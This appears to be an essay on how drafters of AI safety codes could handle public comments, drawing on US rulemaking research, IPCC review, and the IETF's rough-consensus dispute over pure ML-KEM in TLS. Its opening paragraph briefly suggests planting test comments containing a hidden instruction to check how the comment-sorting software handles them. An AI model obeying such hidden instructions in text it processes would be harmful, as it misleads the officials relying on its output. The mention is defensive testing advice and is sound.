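People usually check the software by reading a random sample of comments, preferably without seeing its labels. This is a good way to estimate how often the software makes common mistakes but a poor way to find rare objections. If one comment in a thousand raises a particular point, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing it. Staff should therefore also read everything marked "other", long technical attachments, and, as Najera and colleagues propose, comments on which two models disagree. They can also plant a few test comments, some with an unusual technical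 objection and some with a hidden instruction, and check how they appear in the log.

Publishing the categories lets outsiders spot a missing one. This works best before the drafters decide anything, and the organiser should publish the longer list, the definitions and the prompts alongside them. Publishing the submissions too, as Canada did, lets critics redo the sorting.

Submitters know best what their comments meant, so an organiser could send each of them the points it had extracted and give them a week to correct the list. Whoever wrote E would notice that the fine-tuning point was missing. Some would use the chance to add new arguments, so the organiser should accept only corrections. The EU's drafters received a few hundred submissions on each draft and could have done this by email. With 20,000 comments, an automatic message would work, though many people would ignore it.

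### Should numbers count?

An issue log gives one person's objection the same standing as an objection that 403 people share. Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks numbers should sometimes matter. *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (Mendelson, 2011) starts from the premise that agencies decide questions of fact but also questions of value, such as how much health risk is tolerable, on which officials have no special expertise. Yet agencies seemed to discount comments about values even when they received a great many. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission received over a million comments on its media ownership rules, 99.9% of them opposed, and did not change its position.

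Mendelson does not want comments to count as votes, but thinks a large number should at least make an agency investigate further. An agency that won't do this, Mendelson argues, should admit that public participation has a limited role. *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, a later essay in The Regulatory Review, adds that US law entitles people to submit "data, views, or arguments", so agencies can't ignore views. It also defends form letters, since companies pay professionals to write their comments too.

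The opposing view is that drafters should weigh only the arguments because rulemaking is not a plebiscite, a warning that Randolph May of ACUS endorsed. Commenters choose themselves, so a million opponents may be a small minority or a large majority of the public, and the law directs agencies to consider factors other than popularity.

Much of the dispute goes away once drafters separate questions of fact from questions of value, as they would when deciding what to ask a panel. The number of submissions doesn't help answer a question of fact. On a question of value, such as how much risk is acceptable, 400 letters show that some people care, but not how many others agree. Mendelson's best example involves a largely unfounded fear of airbags. During the Clinton administration, many people asked the Department of Transportation to let them switch off their cars' airbags. The department held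 focus groups and concluded that a public information campaign would be better for safety than letting everyone switch them off.

Drafters of a safety code could do something similar. They could log each objection about values as its own entry, answer it, and commission a survey or a randomly selected panel when unusually many people raise it. Someone who forged 10,000 comments could then at most trigger a survey or panel, and would not control its result.

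## Whether drafters answer comments and change the text

An issue log has one column for the drafters' answer to a comment and another for any change to the text. Researchers also measure these separately, as procedural responsiveness, when the drafter mentions or answers a comment, and substantive responsiveness, when the drafter changes the text in the direction the comment asked for. Either can happen without the other. An agency can explain at length why it rejects a request, and drafters can change a text without saying whose objection persuaded them, as happened with the EU code's performance indicators.

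### What US courts require

The Administrative Procedure Act, which has governed US rulemaking since 1946, requires agencies to consider comments but doesn't explicitly require them to reply, a duty that courts added. Levin (2025) explains in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* that judges had long treated a rule as arbitrary if the agency left a serious objection unanswered. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further, describing answers to significant comments as a required step in the procedure. It said this in passing, in a case about another issue, and lower courts have relied on it ever since.

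Under the usual test, a comment is significant if it is relevant and would require a change to the rule if the agency accepted it. Agencies may ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document, but they can't just say they considered every comment. In 2003 a court of appeals struck down a farm credit rule because the agency had noted that a letter mentioned certain statutes without analysing the letter's argument.

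The test is hard to apply to real comments. Americans who give up the right to develop their land can claim a tax deduction, and a Treasury rule determines who gets the money if conservation later becomes impossible. The New York Land Conservancy warned that this provision might discourage donors. One court of appeals held in 2021 that the Treasury's answer was too cursory. Another held in 2022 that the Treasury did not have to answer the comment, because the conservancy had not made clear how its concerns related to the provision. Levin finds it unclear which court was right. A commenter who wants an answer should therefore name the clause, explain what would go wrong and propose new wording.

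The duty to respond can also be a heavy burden. In 2024 the Supreme Court paused a federal plan to cut air pollution that drifts across state lines. Legal disputes had roughly halved the number of states in the plan, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not given a reasoned answer to the objection that a smaller plan might no longer be cost-effective. Four dissenting justices could find only one comment that raised this point, and they thought it was ambiguous at best. Rulings like this give agencies good reason to write very long answers and their opponents good reason to submit more for them to answer, which helps explain the "packing the record" that Holm and Goodwin found.

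Levin still thinks the duty to answer comments is worth having, and compares it with a bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2011. The bill, which never became law, would have made agencies address a fixed checklist of considerations for every rule, including some that nobody cared about. Answering comments serves the same purpose with less work, because commenters only raise issues that matter to somebody. This argument applies well to AI safety, where drafters can't know in advance which measures will be unworkable.

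However, courts don't require an agency to show that it had an open mind, so it can meet its legal duty even if comments have no realistic chance of changing its decision. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld rules exempting religious organisations from providing contraceptive cover. The agencies had issued the rules before taking comments and then changed almost nothing. A lower court had faulted them for this, but the Supreme Court found no open-mindedness requirement in the Administrative Procedure Act.

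### How often the text changes

Researchers usually measure whether agencies change rules in response to comments by comparing proposed rules with final ones. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* looked at rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change policy much less often. Agencies gave their most detailed answers to comments on a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy in response to them, which makes sense if they write those answers mainly for judges.

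The same pattern appears in a larger study, *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) by Alexander Love, which covers 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and distinguishes citing a comment from changing the binding text. According to *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), about two-thirds of citations came with no responsive change. Some of those comments may have warranted a mention but no change, because they supported the draft or asked for something illegal. The figure also leaves out comments that agencies never cited, so the share of all comments that led to a change could be well below a third.

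*Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 EPA rules between 2012 and 2017. The EPA cited campaigns in its responses, but at lower rates than it cited other comments. The final rules generally did not make the changes that commenters requested, especially those requested by campaigns. Balla and colleagues attribute this to the law, which directs agencies to consider "relevant matter", and form letters contain little of it.

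The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord describes and criticises their method in *Policy Influence*. They tracked five features of each rule:

- how many organisations it covered
- how many activities or substances it covered
- how strict its pollution limits were
- when its deadlines fell
- how much monitoring and reporting it required

Each feature could only go up or down, and all five had equal weight, so a slightly later deadline counted as much as a drastic cut in emissions. Judge-Lord also points out that 1,049 campaigns on 22 rules average nearly 50 per rule, although an EPA rule rarely attracts campaigns from more than two or three coalitions. Many of the 1,049 were therefore parts of the same effort. The Sierra Club's form letters, for example, support the long technical comment its lawyers send, and he argues that researchers should judge the two together.

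Campaigns may also be more useful than they look, because many ask for no change to the text. Brookings' *More than spam?* examined 359 rules that the EPA proposed between 2007 and 2014 and found that 57% of campaigns asked the agency to finalise the rule as proposed. A study that looks for requested changes will miss any success these campaigns have.

### Following individual clauses

A long rule can contain hundreds of separate obligations, and a commenter may care about only one. Fan and Yao therefore used a language model to extract 12,243 obligations from 29 EPA rules and match them with about 70,000 comments. They then checked whether the EPA had kept, edited, substantially changed or dropped each obligation.

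Only 684 obligations, or 5.6%, had a comment that addressed them, and only 168 had five or more. The EPA revised 69.0% of those 168 and 51.5% of the others. The gap may not reflect the comments' influence, because the comparison mixes controversial rules that changed a lot with uncontroversial ones that did not. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones. The 95% confidence interval, 0.83 to 2.87, includes 1, so the result is consistent with comments having no effect.

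The EPA also revised about 6,300 of the 12,243 obligations. Only 684 had drawn a comment, so at least 5,600 of the revised obligations had none. (The software may have missed some comments, and nobody measured how many.) A change to a clause is therefore weak evidence that a comment caused it. Agencies also revise rules because of White House review, litigation and their own second thoughts.

Opposition did not seem to lead to more changes than support did. The EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3% of those that at least one supported, a difference that could be due to chance. Some obligations were in both groups, which makes the comparison less clear.

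The finding about organisations is weaker because software inferred from each comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. Organisations were the majority of commenters on 13 of the 15 heavily discussed obligations that received only editorial changes, compared with 57 of the 100 that changed in substance. This could mean that organisations mostly get wording tidied up. Under a stricter method, however, they were the majority on only 4 of 111 obligations, too few to support any conclusion.

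*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers much more material, with 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. For one analysis, a language model labelled 1,000 pairs, each with a comment and a provision in a final rule.

| Label | Meaning | Share of the 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct uptake | The rule adopts wording from the comment that the proposal did not contain | 13.8% |
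| Responsive | The rule addresses the concern in the agency's own words | 15.8% |
| Topical only | The comment and the provision share a subject, with no sign of influence | 35.0% |
| Opposed | The agency rejected the suggestion | 35.4% |

The sample can't show that agencies act on about 30% of comments, because it excludes comments that the software couldn't match to a provision on the same subject. It also includes only provisions that changed, of which 800 were modified versions of proposed text and 200 were new. This leaves out the most common outcome, since agencies left 80,246 proposed provisions as they were and modified 12,466 across the whole dataset. Direct uptake was much more common for the new provisions (26.0%) than for the modified ones (10.8%), perhaps because agencies often add a provision after somebody points out a gap.

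A person checked 51 pairs that the software had labeled as direct uptake, without seeing the labels, and agreed with the software on 80% of them. The same person found borrowed wording in most of the 19 pairs with other labels, so the software probably missed some uptake.

Drafters can adopt a commenter's words without doing what the commenter wanted. The Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area of airspace that could be active on any weekday. A commenter argued that the area would be used on fewer than 36 days a year, so a temporary restriction would be more suitable. The final rule limits use to 36 days a year. Spangher and colleagues list this among their strongest examples of direct uptake. The limit is a real concession, but the agency still created a restricted area instead of a temporary restriction.

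Their data on agencies' answers are more encouraging for anyone designing an issue log, because a written answer was a fairly reliable guide to what the agency did. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. When an agency agreed with a comment, the comment's wording entered the rule 74% of the time, compared with 2.6% when the agency disagreed.

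Researchers disagree on how often provisions change. Fan and Yao found that the EPA dropped fewer than 2% of obligations, while in the DOCKET data agencies dropped about 43% of proposed provisions. The two studies cover different agencies and periods, but much of the gap probably comes from how the software matches clauses that an agency has moved or rewritten. In Fan and Yao's study, requiring a clause to stay in the same section raised the measured share of substantial changes from 27.4% to 61.8%. If drafters publish a marked-up comparison of two drafts, readers don't have to guess what changed.

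### Why business seems to win

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, is the best-known study of whose comments change rules. They analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that agencies changed rules to suit business commenters but not others. This may be because business has better evidence or more resources, or because it already agreed with the agency.

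The evidence explanation has some support. Spangher and colleagues found that 63% of industry's claims were about economic costs and benefits, which agencies have to weigh for major rules, while individuals' claims were spread over many subjects. In the Brookings data, 45% of industry campaigns referred to a specific part of the proposed policy, compared with 25% of advocacy campaigns. Advocacy campaigns more often used statements such as "I value clean air", which a drafter can't turn into an edit. But none of these studies checked whether industry's evidence was correct, so they show only that industry's comments are easier to use.

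Resources seem to matter too. Judge-Lord had research assistants score how far each final rule moved towards what each coalition of commenters had asked for, from −2 (the opposite) to 2 (most of it). In his main model, a coalition twice as large scored about 0.2 points higher, though the link was much weaker when he left out organisations that lobbied alone. In *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, which covers 182 rules, community groups and tribal governments were among the least successful kinds of organisation. Organisations also need money to read a long rule closely enough to find the clause that will hurt them.

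The best-supported explanation for why some commenters get the rule they want is that they already agreed with the proposal. In Judge-Lord's data on 228 coalitions, those that supported the proposed rule scored about 1.5 points higher on his measure of success than those that opposed it, after allowing for the agency and the president. Part of this gap is automatic, because agencies often finalise a rule without changes, and everyone who liked the proposal then counts as a winner. Once he accounted for whether coalitions supported the proposal, those led by businesses did no better than others. Corporations mostly opposed rules proposed under Obama and were more supportive of those proposed under Trump, so their measured success depends partly on who was president.

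Judge-Lord's sample leans towards contentious rules, while the Yackees studied quieter ones. Both results could be right if business has more influence when few others are watching. Prior agreement doesn't prove that a process is fair, since firms may have helped shape the proposal before anyone else saw it. To find out whether drafters respond to critics, researchers should count only the changes that went against the previous draft and compare how often each kind of participant obtained them.

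### Campaigns aimed at legislators

Form letters may work by influencing politicians, who can pressure an agency or leave it alone. The Federal Trade Commission's proposal for a "Do Not Call" list, which let Americans opt out of telemarketing, received thousands of supportive comments. Officials told Judge-Lord that the response "scared off" the members of Congress whom the industry was relying on to kill the rule. In 2011 an EPA official defended a clean-air rule before a House committee by citing more than 800,000 supportive comments. About two-thirds of these came from organised campaigns, according to Brookings.

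The statistics don't show that this happens often. Judge-Lord found little evidence that coalitions did better when they ran a campaign, and public-interest coalitions that ran one did noticeably worse. He suggests that advocacy groups also campaign on lost causes, to recruit members and donors, while businesses mostly campaign when they expect to win. His abstract reports that coalitions were more successful when they mobilised more members of Congress, but his tables don't support this. Each additional member was associated with a gain of 0.008 points on the five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero given the standard error of 0.023.

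A voluntary AI code gives campaigners even less to work with, because legislators don't vote on it.

### A panel that answers every comment

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, goes further than US agencies by requiring its authors to respond in writing to every review comment, significant or not.

The review has two main rounds. Experts who register and declare their expertise comment on a first draft, usually over about eight weeks. The authors revise it and send a second draft to both experts and governments. Reviewers enter each comment in a spreadsheet with the page and line it refers to, and the authors write a response beside it. Each chapter has review editors, who are scientists who did not write it. They check that the authors have given every substantive comment appropriate consideration. When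 the report is finished, the panel publishes the drafts, comments and responses.

For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with 78,007 comments, or about 333 each. If each comment took ten minutes, each author would have spent about 56 hours on them. The authors are unpaid, and the report took nearly four years.

This system does very well at answering each distinct objection, and readers can trace many changes to a particular comment. But reviewers learn little from some responses, such as "noted" or "taken into account". The responses also come out after the report, so a reviewer who gets a bad answer can't challenge it in time to change the report.

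Authors who answer every comment can still miss the most important ones. The panel's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Reviewers had queried the passage, but the authors left the date in. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, examined the panel's procedures and recommended that review editors first identify the most important issues. Authors would then answer those in detail, answer other substantive comments briefly, and leave editorial comments unanswered.

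Climate reports and safety codes also differ in subject. The panel's scientific chapters deal mostly with questions of fact, where a reviewer can point to a missing study. Many objections to a safety code will be about values, and even careful answers to those may not convince the commenters.

### What an AI code could copy

The EU's drafters received 354 submissions on their first draft. If each made 20 points, answering all 7,080 at ten minutes each would take 1,180 hours, or about 91 hours for each of the 13 chairs and vice-chairs. That would hardly have been possible in the five weeks before the second draft came out. But many of the points were surely duplicates. If sorting reduced them to 1,000 distinct objections, and the chairs spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take about 26 hours per person.

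| The climate panel's rule | Version for an AI code | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each comment refers to a page and line | Each comment names a measure and, if possible, suggests new wording | Harder for people who don't read legal drafts, so staff should find the right clause for them |
| Authors respond to every comment | Drafters answer every distinct objection once, in the issue log | About 26 hours per drafter for each draft, plus the sorting |
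| Review editors check the responses | Two or more people outside the drafting team check the answers and can send weak ones back | Fees, and perhaps an extra week for each draft |
| Responses come out after the report | Answers come out with the next draft, while people can still object | Drafters must finish the answers before they publish, and firms may want some facts kept confidential |

The review editors would probably be the most useful addition. They could publish a list of objections the drafters hadn't answered, though they couldn't strike down a text as a judge can. They would have to be free of financial ties to AI companies and to the groups that lobby against them. Such people are hard to find because many researchers in the field have worked for one or the other.

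An organiser shouldn't set a target for the share of comments that lead to changes, because drafters could meet it by accepting requests for clearer wording, which are the easiest to win, while rejecting every request to change what companies have to do. It would be more useful to report the two kinds of request separately, and to show how many changes to companies' obligations went against the previous draft and who asked for them.

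## Deciding without a vote in the Internet Engineering Task Force

Review editors can complain that drafters have ignored an objection, but a complaint doesn't stop the text. By contrast, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards behind email and the web, in principle can't move a document forward while a serious technical objection is unanswered, however many people support it. The IETF has no members and takes no formal votes on its standards. Its motto comes from the computer scientist Dave Clark, who said in 1992 that it rejects "kings, presidents and voting" and believes in "rough consensus and running code".

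### How a working group runs

Two documents in the IETF's Request for Comments (RFC) series, where it publishes its documents, contain most of the rules. RFC 2026, from 1996, sets out how a proposal becomes a standard, and *Working Group Guidelines* (RFC 2418; Bradner, 1998) describes the groups that do the drafting. The IETF is revising both. Its draft replacement for RFC 2418 keeps the principle that people take part as individual engineers and do not represent organisations.

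A document usually goes through five steps:

1. The Internet Engineering Steering Group approves a charter with the working group's task and milestones. Most members of the steering group are area directors, senior volunteers who each look after a field such as security.
2. Anyone can join the working group's mailing list and argue there. The group also holds meetings but has to confirm its decisions on the list, so people who couldn't travel can still object.
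3. Editors write down what the group decides. Chairs, whom an area director appoints, run the discussion and judge whether the group agrees.
4. When the text seems finished, the chairs issue a working group last call, often for two weeks, to find any remaining objections.
5. The steering group issues a second last call to the whole IETF, in which anyone may comment, and then decides whether to publish. A member who finds a serious problem can hold the document up but has to explain what would resolve it.

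Anyone who thinks the chairs misjudged the consensus can appeal to the area director, then to the steering group, and then to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate committee. A final appeal can go to the board of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation, but only on the grounds that the rules themselves are unfair. Participants in the EU's code of practice had no comparable way to challenge how the drafters treated them.

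### Asking who can't live with a proposal

*On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick 2014, RFC 7282) gives the fullest account of how chairs should judge consensus. Pete Resnick, then at the chipmaker Qualcomm, wrote this advisory document because many chairs had started to let majorities win.

Resnick begins with a chair who has to choose between two data formats. The chair asks whether everyone is OK with format A, and several people object. Even more object to format B, so the group seems deadlocked. Engineers nearly always have to trade one advantage against another, so somebody will dislike any choice. Resnick thinks the chair should instead ask whether anyone can't live with format A, and why. People who merely prefer B will mostly keep quiet, and the group can examine the remaining objections one at a time.

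This is why Resnick cares more about lack of disagreement than about agreement. But he adds that a proposal nobody objects to has no useful consensus behind it if nobody cares about it either. He also notes that people sometimes stop objecting for bad reasons. One participant may be too tired to go on, or two may agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals. Such a trade would satisfy a chair looking for agreement, but it leaves two problems in the document unsolved.

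The group must deal with every objection, and consensus is "rough" when someone still objects afterward. In Resnick's example, an objector finds protocol X clumsy and prefers the more elegant Y. The others agree, but they already have a lot of working code similar to X and consider an untested replacement too risky. The chair can then go ahead with X, but has to explain to the objector why the group did not accommodate the concern.

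Chairs at IETF meetings sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The chair uses the hum to decide where to start the discussion. If "foo" gets a louder hum than "bar", the chair can invite people who dislike foo to explain what is wrong with it. If one of them identifies a fatal flaw, the group moves on to bar. Resnick even accepts a coin flip for choosing the starting point, because the group still has to deal with every objection afterwards. A show of hands would serve the same purpose, but it makes people think that the count matters. Hums are imperfect too, because some people hum louder than others and the order of the questions can change the result.

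This leads to the document's two most surprising examples. In one, 100 people support a protocol and a few object that it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down. If nobody responds to the objection, there is no consensus, even if all 100 supporters say the protocol is ready. In the other, a group of about six experts has considered one member's clever alternative algorithm and rejected it as too risky. The member then recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues, to demand it. The chair asks each of them whether they have any new information, and nobody answers. The chair may then declare rough consensus, with about five people in favour of the group's decision and 100 against.

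Resnick admits that this second case is very hard to judge and would be harder still on appeal. He also contradicts part of Bradner's text, which states that 51% of a group isn't rough consensus and "99% is better than rough". That wording implies that percentages matter, and only Bradner's document has formal authority. Participants on either side of a dispute can therefore quote an IETF document in their favour, which became important in 2026.

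### A testing commitment on the list

Suppose a working group is drafting an AI safety commitment: "Before releasing a model, the provider will give it one attempt at each of 50 hacking tasks and will not release it if it solves more than ten."

One researcher objects that real attackers can try more than once. If a model has a 5% chance of solving any task on a single attempt, it will solve two or three of the 50 and pass easily. An attacker who runs the model 50 times on the same task will fail every time with a probability of 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. That attacker could expect to solve about 46 of the 50 tasks. (The calculation assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely.)

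Nobody replies to the researcher. During the last call, 100 people post the same message: "I support this commitment. It is ready to publish." The messages are slightly useful to the chair as evidence of support, but none of them answers the researcher's objection. The chair should restate the objection on the list and ask whether anyone can answer it.

| What happens next | What the chair does |
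|---|---|
| Nobody answers | Finds no consensus and sends the text back to the editors |
| A supporter shows from test data that models which fail a task ten times almost never solve it later | Asks the researcher whether this settles the point, and can declare rough consensus if the group finds the data convincing |
| The group agrees with the researcher and requires 50 attempts per task | Holds another last call on the new wording |
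| The group accepts the calculation but decides that 2,500 runs cost too much | Checks that the group has considered what a missed danger could lead to, then records the objection and the reason for rejecting it |

Suppose the group chose 50 attempts after a long discussion of the cost, and 100 employees of one developer write in to say that this is too expensive. The chair asks each of them for information the group hasn't considered. If nobody has any, the text stays the same. If one employee replies that the estimate left out the staff time needed to check 2,500 results, the group has to deal with that new objection even though it came from an organised campaign.

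### Why floods fail, and what the method depends on

Sending more copies of a message doesn't add to the list of open objections. Under Resnick's rules, nobody would have gained an advantage from the number of net neutrality comments, which ran into the millions.

The method is much weaker against many different objections. When Resnick wrote in 2014, inventing 100 plausible technical problems took an expert a lot of work, but language models have made it easy. A chair can ask the senders to defend their points, as with the recruited colleagues, but the senders can use a model to write those replies too.

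The chair therefore needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad argument, and enough trust from the group for people to accept that judgment. A shared aim helps because the chair can judge an objection against the charter rather than by personal taste. Running code also helps because it can settle an argument about facts. RFC 2026 lets a specification reach the higher levels of standard only after at least two independent teams have built versions that work together.

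One exchange on the mailing list shows how practical experience helps. In November 2025 engineers were discussing whether old network equipment would drop the larger opening messages that some new encryption methods need. John Mattsson of Ericsson expected the problem to last into the 2030s. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, replied that his company had tried a workaround on connections from its own servers to the websites behind them. The connecting server sends a smaller message first, and Cloudflare had seen no problems with this. Westerbaan also said which part of the question his data did not cover.

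### Three last calls on one encryption method

That exchange came during the IETF's most bitter recent dispute about consensus, over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A large quantum computer could break the older method that browsers and servers use to agree on a secret key, so the US standards agency standardised a replacement, ML-KEM, in 2024. A "hybrid" connection uses both methods and stays secret as long as one of them is unbroken, while a "pure" connection uses only ML-KEM.

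Deirdre Connolly, a cryptographer, wrote a draft describing how to use pure ML-KEM in TLS. Opponents thought it reckless to drop the older protection, which adds very little overhead. Supporters wanted a stable specification for customers, including governments, whose rules call for ML-KEM on its own.

| When | Question to the working group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Should it take on the draft? | 23 for, 6 against, 1 undecided; the chairs found rough consensus |
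| November 2025 | Is the draft ready to publish? | No consensus |
| February 2026 | Is the revised draft ready? | It did not go forward; opponents counted 21 for and 22 against |
| June–July 2026 | Should the group publish such a document at all? | Rough consensus, according to the chairs |

The chairs handled the November call much as Resnick recommends. In *WG Last Call* (Salowey, 2025), co-chair Joseph Salowey reported that the largest number of participants wanted to publish the draft as it was. He still found no consensus and asked Connolly to work on the open issues, including the reasons to prefer the hybrid.

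Some objections did change the rules. Salowey (2026), in *WG Last Call*, explained that by the third call the group had agreed to recommend a hybrid method and not the pure one. It had also banned the reuse of key material across connections, which earlier guidance had only discouraged. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, the draft's most persistent opponent, accepted in *WG Last Call* (2026) that a rule change had met one of the objections.

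The second call ran from 12 to 27 February 2026. In April, a post on Bernstein's blog, cr.yp.to (2026), accused the chairs of hiding a result that had gone against them. The count of 22 to 21 comes from *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Lee, 2026), a message urging outsiders to oppose the draft, so neither account is neutral. During the February call, Kobeissi (2026) asked the chairs to treat one technical concern as a "blocking objection", and another participant answered that rough consensus is "not veto-based". Resnick's rules partly support both. A serious objection blocks a document until the group has dealt with it, but the chair, not the objector, decides when that has happened.

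The third call went badly. Salowey asked people to say whether they supported publication and to refrain from further discussion, because most of the arguments had come up many times. The request was understandable after more than a year of quarrelling, but it was close to the closing poll that Resnick warns against. Some participants kept discussing the draft anyway. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that ML-KEM reveals the raw output of a device's random number generator to the other party, which could help an attacker if the generator is weak, and the chairs had a warning added. The draft might have gone out without that warning if everyone had complied with Salowey's request.

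On 19 July, Salowey declared rough consensus. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that the chairs estimated support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and the method. Salowey replied that the emails were public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs would not release a more detailed analysis.

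Without that analysis, even basic facts are in dispute. Ivezic, a consultant, writes that more people supported publication than opposed it. According to an August post on cr.yp.to (2026), there were 82 opponents, and supporters made up under half of those who spoke. Bernstein, who had recruited volunteers for the opposition, names six US National Security Agency (NSA) employees who supported publication, one of whom had never written to the list before. In the thread Lee started, Dukhovni (2026) complained that campaigns for votes from outsiders had undermined the call, while Gutmann (2026) thought both sides had tried to stack it.

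Bernstein argues that no change to the draft could satisfy 75 of the opponents. The group could still reach rough consensus, because it has to answer objections but doesn't have to accept them. But the chairs had a poor reason for setting newcomers aside. A contributor to *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* argued that chairs are free to ignore people who join only to register opposition. Resnick instead asks whether the newcomers, whoever they are, have an informed reply to the answers the group has already given. Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible result but faults the chairs for publishing a fraction without showing how they chose the people in it, or why they considered each main objection answered.

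In November 2025, Paul Wouters, the area director, reviewed the decision to adopt the draft and answered the main objections in an email on the IETF (2025) mailing list, so readers who disagree with him can see his reasons. Some opponents had called the lack of a second layer a basic flaw. Wouters replied that nobody knew of such a flaw in ML-KEM, and that it was odd to demand an urgent move to new algorithms while arguing that they might be fundamentally broken. Others feared that buyers would take any RFC as a recommendation. He answered that without an RFC, the IETF would have nowhere to publish its warnings.

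That review took about seven months to get. Bernstein had complained on 15 April 2025, the day the chairs announced their decision. The steering group denied his appeal on procedural grounds and told him to refile it (IESG, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, 2025). After another appeal, the IESG (2025) acknowledged that it was still unresolved whether the working group had reached rough consensus, and asked for an evaluation. The Architecture Board rejected a further appeal on 30 June 2026, after the third last call had begun. The board later clarified that the chairs had stayed within their discretion but that the area director's early summary of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record" (quoted in Wouters, 2026).

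The IESG (2026) invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August. By 12 October, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) was waiting for its final edit, according to its status page. It will be an informational document, not a standard. The opponents failed to stop publication, but they won a label for the pure method. The official registry will list the method with an "N", which means that the IETF has made no statement on its suitability.

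### Companies in a body of individuals

The rules say that participants speak for themselves, but most of them have employers. Bernstein lists nine of the 14 steering group members as having ties to the NSA or to companies with US defence business, and says the same of a majority of the Architecture Board. One of the nine, Deb Cooley, retired from the NSA in 2024 and is now the area director responsible for the draft, so an appeal against the chairs' July decision would go to her first.

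These lists suggest possible conflicts of interest but don't show influence. They include very large companies, such as Cisco and Google, that do far more business outside defence, and Bernstein is an interested party. Participants' own statements are better evidence. Bernstein quotes a Cisco employee saying that the company would implement the pure method because a customer was willing to buy it. Wouters cited an existing "international market segment" as a reason to adopt the draft, and the chairs cited letters from three other industry bodies that wanted a stable document to refer to.

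The emphasis on running code favours companies in a similar way. An engineer at a firm with millions of users can report what happened when the firm deployed something, which an academic usually can't do. This evidence is legitimate, but it lets whoever ships a product first help decide what counts as practical. Commercial rivalry has also slowed the IETF's standards, since firms with competing products have less reason to agree.

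### Where the aim itself is in dispute

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards and also works by consensus, tried for most of the 2010s to standardise Do Not Track, a signal from a browser that its user did not want to be followed across websites. The signal was easy to build, but privacy advocates wanted companies that received it to stop collecting data, while much of the advertising industry wanted to keep collecting it and only stop using it to target ads. In 2012, Microsoft announced that its browser would send the signal by default, and advertisers objected that a default was not a user's choice. Their main trade alliance left the talks in 2013, and the W3C closed the group in 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work. Firefox dropped the setting in 2025. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, has done better, largely because California law requires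 businesses to honour it.

The IETF's AI Preferences working group, which started in early 2025, has a similar problem. It wants website owners to be able to state whether AI developers may use their content, for example for training models. Agreeing on a vocabulary for these statements is harder than attaching them to web pages, because publishers, search engines and AI developers have different interests in where "search" ends and "AI" begins. The group planned to finish its main documents by August 2025 but was still arguing about the vocabulary at the end of that year. Its charter excludes enforcement, so even an agreed vocabulary would depend on companies choosing to respect the stated preferences.

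In both groups the engineers could test whether a message arrives. No test could show them what the recipient ought to do about it.

### What drafters of safety commitments could borrow

The question "who can't live with this, and why?" works on any subject, and neither it nor a poll requires running code. The EU's chairs could have asked the question about each measure in a draft and published the replies as the start of an issue log. They could also have used polls at the start of a meeting to decide which objection to discuss first.

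Separating the editor from the chair would also help. In the EU process, the same people wrote the text and judged the objections to it. In an IETF group, the person who decides whether an objection has been answered is normally not the person who wrote the disputed text. (Connolly is also a chair of the TLS group, but her two co-chairs issued the last calls.) The TLS dispute suggests further rules. Chairs should announce before a call whose responses they will consider, and afterwards publish a log of the main objections, much as Wouters did in his email. If they mention a proportion, they should also publish the count.

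Appeals are worth copying only if they are fast. A drafting group could appoint two or three outsiders to decide within, say, two weeks whether the drafters had answered a particular objection. The outsiders would not judge whether the answer was right, so they wouldn't need to know more about AI than the drafters do.

Drafters can partly imitate the IETF's use of running code. Before adopting the 50-task test, they could have three developers and an independent laboratory each follow the text to test the same model. If one reports four solved tasks and another 19, the wording is too loose. The trial would also show what the test costs, which would settle many claims that a measure is unworkable. It would not show that a model which solves ten tasks is safe enough to release.

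The IETF's method fits questions like that worst. If 100 people think that a limit of ten solved tasks accepts too much risk, a chair can't properly declare their objection answered, because no calculation could prove them wrong. The TLS group had a mild version of this problem. Wouters concluded that the case against publication rested more on "personal opinions of risk and trust" than on shared facts. That is fair, but the case for publication also rested on opinions about risk.

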